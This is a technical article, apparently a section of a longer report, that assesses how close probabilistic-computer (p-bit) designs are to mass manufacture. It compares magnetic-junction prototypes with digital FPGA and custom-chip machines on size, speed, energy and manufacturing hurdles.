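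## How far is the design from a chip that can be manufactured at scale?

The largest p-computer built with magnetic junctions has 250 of them on a circuit board, while the largest all-digital one has a million p-bits. The DAC-free design depends on magnetic junctions, and its developers have not reported a chip that contains both the junctions and the new circuit.

### Junctions on circuit boards

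Most magnetic p-computers use separate junctions connected to control circuits by cable. These machines have around 100 p-bits, according to Tohoku University's Japanese press release *世界初、半導体集積スピントロニクス Pビット実証* (2026). The university expects practical uses to need more than 1,000, which would require putting the junctions and control circuits on the same piece of silicon.

The Singapore machine with 250 junctions is larger, but it still consists of separate parts: a board of junctions, ordinary packaged transistors, converters and a programmable chip (FPGA). Unlike the junctions in the DAC-free design, its junctions are stable, like the ones in magnetic memory, and flip only when a circuit drives them. For each new bit, the machine resets the junction to its high-resistance state. The FPGA then calculates the weighted sum, and a 10-microsecond pulse flips the junction with a probability that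 depends on the pulse's strength. The machine repeats this cycle 12,500 times a second, so the 250 junctions make 3.125 million updates per second.

*250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine* describes three problems with stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions (sMTJs) that led the team to choose stable junctions instead. The tiny free layer in an sMTJ is hard to make uniformly, changes in the surroundings affect how the junction switches, and the circuit has to read its state before it flips again. Stable junctions are more uniform, but the 250 in this machine still responded noticeably differently to the same voltage, so the FPGA had to shift and rescale the input to each one.

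The machine used 444 p-bits to factor 11,970,307 into 3,673 and 3,259. It could handle more p-bits than it has junctions because one junction can supply random bits for several p-bits in turn.

A team led by Pedram Khalili at Northwestern University moved part of a probabilistic computer onto a custom chip and published the result in *Nature Electronics* in 2025. According to Northwestern Engineering's *A Scalable Probabilistic Computer*, the chip is digital and uses a 130-nanometer process. Its random bits come from a voltage-controlled magnetic tunnel junction outside the chip, connected through a separate circuit board. A voltage pulse briefly lowers the energy barrier between the junction's two states, and heat then helps determine which state it ends up in.

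All the p-bits on the Northwestern chip update together, so the chip does not use self-coloring. Kerem Camsari, who worked on both this chip and the DAC-free design, said that the synchronized version can match designs in which each p-bit updates independently. The team tested the chip on factoring problems and used simulated designs to estimate what newer manufacturing processes would allow. Khalili expects a junction and a few transistors to replace the thousands of transistors in a conventional random number generator, but this will save chip area only once the junction is on the chip.

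### The first p-bit on a silicon chip

Tohoku University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the magnetic junctions on the chip in work published on May 26, 2026. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* reports that the American chipmaker SkyWater Technology made the transistors and lower wiring in its 130-nanometer process. Researchers at Tohoku then added the junctions and upper electrodes.

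The handover between the two was delicate. Yoon and colleagues had the wafers made without the top metal layer, because magnetic junctions need a very smooth surface and each extra layer adds roughness. This exposed tungsten contacts that can oxidize in air, so the wafers immediately received a protective coating, which the researchers later removed with a mild cleaning process. After checking that the contacts still conducted properly, they deposited the magnetic layers at room temperature and cut them into circles and ellipses with effective diameters of 50 to 80 nanometers.

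The team tested a junction alone, then a junction with one transistor, and finally a complete p-bit. The complete p-bit's output fluctuated at random, and its average followed the input voltage. The junctions varied widely, partly because the team had deliberately made them in different sizes and shapes. Their low resistances ranged from 2.5 to 8 kilohms, and their high resistances were 50% to 100% greater.

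Tohoku University calls this the world's first magnetic p-bit built on a single silicon chip with semiconductor manufacturing processes. Earlier devices met only some of these conditions. Aadit and colleagues mention on-chip p-bits that paired sMTJs with transistors made from two-dimensional materials. The 2025 prototype in *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction* used junctions and memristors that were both compatible with standard chips, but it passed signals between separate chips.

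The May 2026 result is for a single p-bit, not a network. This is not the DAC-free p-bit; a voltage sets its odds, so it would still need a converter. The result is also indirect evidence about the December 2025 experiment. Shunsuke Fukami helped develop both p-bits, and if the 2026 device was the first of its kind, the measured DAC-free p-bits must have used junctions that were not on the same chip as their circuits.

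Combining the two designs into an integrated DAC-free p-bit would require a new circuit layout and either much faster junctions or clocked memory cells in place of the delay lines. Most junctions on the Tohoku and NIST chip are so slow that the delay lines would be impractically long.

Tohoku University says chips with around a million p-bits are now within reach, noting that companies already sell magnetic memory chips with between a million and a billion bits. These memory chips are good evidence that factories can place enough junctions on a chip, but weaker evidence that they can make a million sMTJs with suitable switching speeds.

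### A million digital p-bits

Digital p-computers avoid these problems by using pseudo-random numbers and ordinary transistors. The Santa Barbara group ran its first networked machine on two FPGAs in 2023 and expanded it to six in 2024. In 2025 it reached a million p-bits on 18 FPGAs, with a Siemens system normally used to test chip designs. The university describes the machine built by Aadit and colleagues as a testbed, not a finished product.

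The machine makes a trillion updates per second. Each FPGA stores the couplings for its part of the network in its own memory. When a connection links two FPGAs, both store its coupling, so they need to exchange only the p-bit values, at one bit each.

A p-bit at the edge of one FPGA may therefore use an old value from a neighbor on another. Aadit and colleagues derived a rule for how fast the p-bits can update before this starts to harm the result:

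f_p ≤ f_c / (2NC)

Here f_p is how many times each p-bit updates per second, f_c is the speed of the communication clock, and N is the number of color groups. C measures how crowded the busiest connection is, based on how many values must cross, how far they travel and how many wires are available.

The team tested the rule on the six-FPGA machine with a spin glass of 50,653 p-bits. The formula gave about 305 ticks of the communication clock per p-bit update, and in the experiments the solutions stopped improving at about 300. With a 100-megahertz communication clock, each p-bit can therefore update about 330,000 times per second without loss of quality.

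Breaking the rule can still save time. When the team raised the update rate 500-fold, from 100,000 to 50 million per second, the machine reached a moderately good energy 410 times faster, but a much better energy only 62 times faster, because old values slow progress more as the search nears the best solution.

The million-p-bit machine showed the same pattern over a smaller range. At a million updates per p-bit per second, its solutions improved at the same rate as those of a GPU working on the undivided problem, within the experiment's uncertainty. At three million updates per second, it reached two target energies 2.8 and 2.2 times faster, but each round of updates achieved less. At higher speeds, the FPGAs could not stay synchronized.

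The rule suggests that fast magnetic junctions would be hard to use across several chips. A junction that produces a new value every 5 nanoseconds makes 200 million updates per second. If a magnetic machine needed the same 305 ticks of the communication clock per update, that clock would have to run at 61 gigahertz. Designers could add wires between chips, divide the network differently or accept old values, but faster junctions alone would not speed up such a machine without some loss of accuracy.

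The number of p-bits is also a limited measure of progress. The main test problem has three million couplings, which take up about 3 megabytes. Aadit and colleagues note that this would fit in the fast on-chip memory of a single modern GPU. So the problem does not need 18 chips, and the machine is more useful as a test of how to divide larger networks among chips.

### Custom digital chips

Four small custom chips provide better evidence about manufacturing than a rack of FPGAs. Wu, Raut and colleagues, including Camsari and Aadit, connected the four chips into one machine with 27,648 p-bits, each with up to 15 neighbors (*A 28nm 27,648-Spin Multichip Digital Ising Accelerator with Pegasus Connectivity*, 2026).

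Each chip holds 6,912 p-bits but has only 54 update circuits, so each circuit updates 128 p-bits in turn. To update a p-bit, a circuit reads all of that p-bit's couplings from memory at once, then uses a lookup table and a pseudo-random number, as Purdue's digital chip does. Each chip updates its boundary p-bits half a round before their neighbors on the next chip need the new values, so the data has time to arrive.

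The four chips make 30 billion updates per second and together draw about 36 milliwatts, or 1.2 picojoules per update. This figure includes communication between the chips but not the separate FPGA that loads each problem. The six-FPGA machine used roughly 60 to 70 picojoules per update at its fastest setting. On a spin glass with all 27,648 p-bits, the chips converged in 1.4 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor took 1.45 seconds.

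In one test on a harder problem, with strongly conflicting couplings, the machine found the exact lowest energy in only two of sixteen runs, after 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. A single chip can run at 250 megahertz, but difficulty distributing the clock signal limited the four-chip machine to 140. The team says it can add chips with almost no loss of efficiency, but for machines of more than two chips, that claim rests on simulations.

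### The chip with three million p-bits

The largest proposed digital chip comes from a dispute about quantum computing. In 2023, researchers reported that a D-Wave quantum annealer had an advantage over standard algorithms on three-dimensional spin glasses. Each method's solutions got closer to the lowest possible energy when it ran longer, but the annealer improved faster. Running ten times longer reduced the remaining energy gap about sixfold on the annealer and about threefold with simulated quantum annealing, a competing method.

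Chowdhury and colleagues tested a different version of that method on 300 problems of the same kind and kept the best solution found by any of its linked copies. With about 2,850 copies, this version improved as fast as the annealer, while parallel tempering reached lower energies with far fewer copies. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* on October 16, 2025, according to UC Santa Barbara.

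This is strong evidence against a quantum advantage on these problems, but it doesn't show that a p-computer chip beat the annealer, because the group ran the algorithms on ordinary processors. It compared how quickly solutions improved as runs got longer, then asked whether a chip could hold all the copies at once.

Chowdhury and colleagues laid out up to five copies of the design, about 13,400 p-bits in total, using an open-source design kit for a 7-nanometer process. The chip area grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. In an April 2025 version of the paper, they extrapolated to 2,850 copies, or 7.66 million p-bits, on a chip 28.6 millimeters on each side.

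UC Santa Barbara's *New UCSB research shows p-computers can solve spin-glass problems faster than quantum* gives a smaller figure of three million p-bits, for a chip that Camsari said TSMC "could build today". He said he had "100% trust in the simulation".

That confidence is reasonable for the basic circuits, which use only standard transistors, but less so for the whole chip. The 7.66-million estimate is 570 times larger than the biggest layout, and at 819 square millimeters the chip would be close to the largest area that a standard lithography machine can expose at once. The design kit also models a generic 7-nanometer process, so engineers would have to redo the layout with TSMC's design rules. A full-size chip would also have problems with clock distribution, heat and defects that don't appear in a small block.

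### What the junctions would have to save

The gap between magnetic and digital hardware is large even when counting only machines that exist.

| Hardware | Size | Updates per second | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku and NIST chip | One p-bit tested | About 1,000 or fewer with a typical junction | sMTJ |
| Singapore machine | 250 junctions | 3.1 million | Stable magnetic junctions |
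| Four 28-nanometer chips | 27,648 p-bits | 30 billion | Pseudo-random numbers |
| 18 FPGAs | 1 million p-bits | 1 trillion | Pseudo-random numbers |

A p-computer can therefore scale up without magnetic devices, and adding them makes sense only if they save enough area or energy to justify a more complicated manufacturing process. Delacour and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the DAC-free paper, argue that no single device technology defines probabilistic computing. They consider it more important to design the hardware and algorithms together around randomness that engineers can control.

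The junctions could use less energy than digital circuits. The projected chip with a million magnetic p-bits would use 0.02 picojoules per update, 60 times less than the four digital chips. If the complete system drew 100 watts, the upper limit that Kurebayashi and colleagues expect, it would use 12 times less. The Singapore team's projection for a million stable junctions, about 0.1 picojoules per random bit, gives the same ratio. But the magnetic figures are projections, while the digital figure was measured on a process that is more than a decade old. A newer process would reduce the digital figure.

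The area that magnetic p-bits save depends on whether the digital p-bits they replace share a circuit. Singh and colleagues count about 5,150 transistors in an all-digital p-bit with a simple random number generator. If 128 p-bits share one such circuit, as on the 28-nanometer chips, that is about 40 transistors each. Each p-bit also needs 160 bits of memory for its couplings and bias, which take about 960 transistors at the usual six per bit. Replacing each p-bit's share of the circuit with a three-transistor magnetic p-bit would save less than 4% of its roughly 1,000 transistors.

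Junctions are more attractive in a machine that gives every p-bit its own circuit, so that many more can update at once. Each digital p-bit would then take about 6,100 transistors, including its memory. A DAC-free p-bit with the 300-gate delay line from the OR-gate example would take at least 600 transistors plus the same memory, about a quarter as many in total. This rough count omits the weighted-sum circuits that both versions would need, but it suggests that the DAC-free design would be most useful in large, fully parallel networks, the kind that self-coloring is meant for.

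### TSMC's part in the work

Tohoku University named TSMC as a collaborator on the DAC-free p-bit but did not say what the company contributed. TSMC could have supplied junctions, transistors, design advice or some combination. Seven of the paper's 16 authors appear nowhere else on the Santa Barbara group's publication list, and some of them may be TSMC employees. TSMC has relevant experience because it already manufactures magnetic memory built into ordinary chips.

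The partners have announced nothing to suggest that TSMC plans to manufacture the p-bit. Tohoku University described the design as compatible with modern semiconductor manufacturing. This is plausible because delay circuits are standard and factories already make similar junctions, but it does not mean that TSMC has a production process for chips full of sMTJs. OPUS Lab was more modest, calling the work a key step toward scalable machines that combine standard transistors with another technology.

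TSMC's role in the digital chips is clearer. According to *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines* (2026), the four accelerator chips use TSMC's 28-nanometer process. This is ordinary contract manufacturing, and the chips have no magnetic junctions.

A year after the announcement, there is no sign of a chip with the DAC-free circuit. OPUS Lab's publication list at the end of November 2026 includes the original conference paper but no follow-up reporting such a chip. The lab's newer hardware papers include work on the million-p-bit machine and the digital 28-nanometer chips. Kemal Selcuk, the first author of the DAC-free paper, co-wrote the paper on the digital chips. The group may have unpublished work, and chips often take more than a year to design, make and test. Camsari has also co-founded a company called Flucta to sell probabilistic hardware for running AI models, but neither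 Flucta nor the university has publicly linked the company to the DAC-free p-bit.

### Obstacles to manufacture

The main obstacle specific to the junctions is making them uniform. Suppose the timing circuit can correct for the variation in 99.9% of them. A chip with 512 p-bits would then have a 60% chance of containing no bad junctions, but a chip with a million would contain about 1,000. Memory makers deal with defects by adding spare cells and error correction. A p-computer could also have spares, but each one would need connections to the neighbors of the p-bit it replaces. Alternatively, software could leave the bad p-bits unused and arrange the problem around them.

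The remaining junctions would need individual calibration. Measuring a p-bit's odds to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 independent random bits. Collecting them takes roughly 13 microseconds with a junction that produces a new bit every 5 nanoseconds, or 2.5 seconds with one that takes a millisecond. Counters on the chip could measure many p-bits at once, so the initial calibration should be manageable, but repeating it whenever the temperature changes would be more of a burden.

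Memory and wiring are problems for every p-computer, and removing the DACs does not solve them. Onizawa, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Stochastic Simulated Annealing Processor for Fully Connected 2048-Spin Optimization*, designed a digital chip on which every p-bit can influence every other. Its couplings take up 16 megabits of memory, with 4 bits for each of about 4.2 million entries. The whole chip measures 3 by 4 millimeters. Groups of 16 p-bits share their random numbers, so smaller sources of randomness would save little.

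Doubling the number of p-bits in a fully connected network quadruples the memory it needs. At the same 4 bits per entry, a million p-bits would need about 500 gigabytes, or half that if the chip stored each pair only once. This is why the million-p-bit machine uses sparse networks. Sparse networks also make it easier to keep the wires short, which is necessary for self-coloring if the junctions are fast.

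Sparse hardware makes programming harder, because many real problems have more connections than the chip provides. For those problems, software represents one variable with several p-bits and couples them strongly so that they agree. On the 28-nanometer chips, a problem with 32 fully connected variables needs 133 p-bits. Factoring 899 into 31 and 29 took 205 variables but 2,601 p-bits, an average of nearly 13 per variable. A chip with a million p-bits could therefore hold far fewer than a million variables of a densely connected problem.

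Each time the temperature changes, a host computer has to reload the couplings of the four 28-nanometer chips, about 550 kilobytes in total. The DAC-free design could remove this programming step by changing the delays instead. Users would still need software to translate each problem into couplings, fit it to the chip's connections and choose an annealing schedule.
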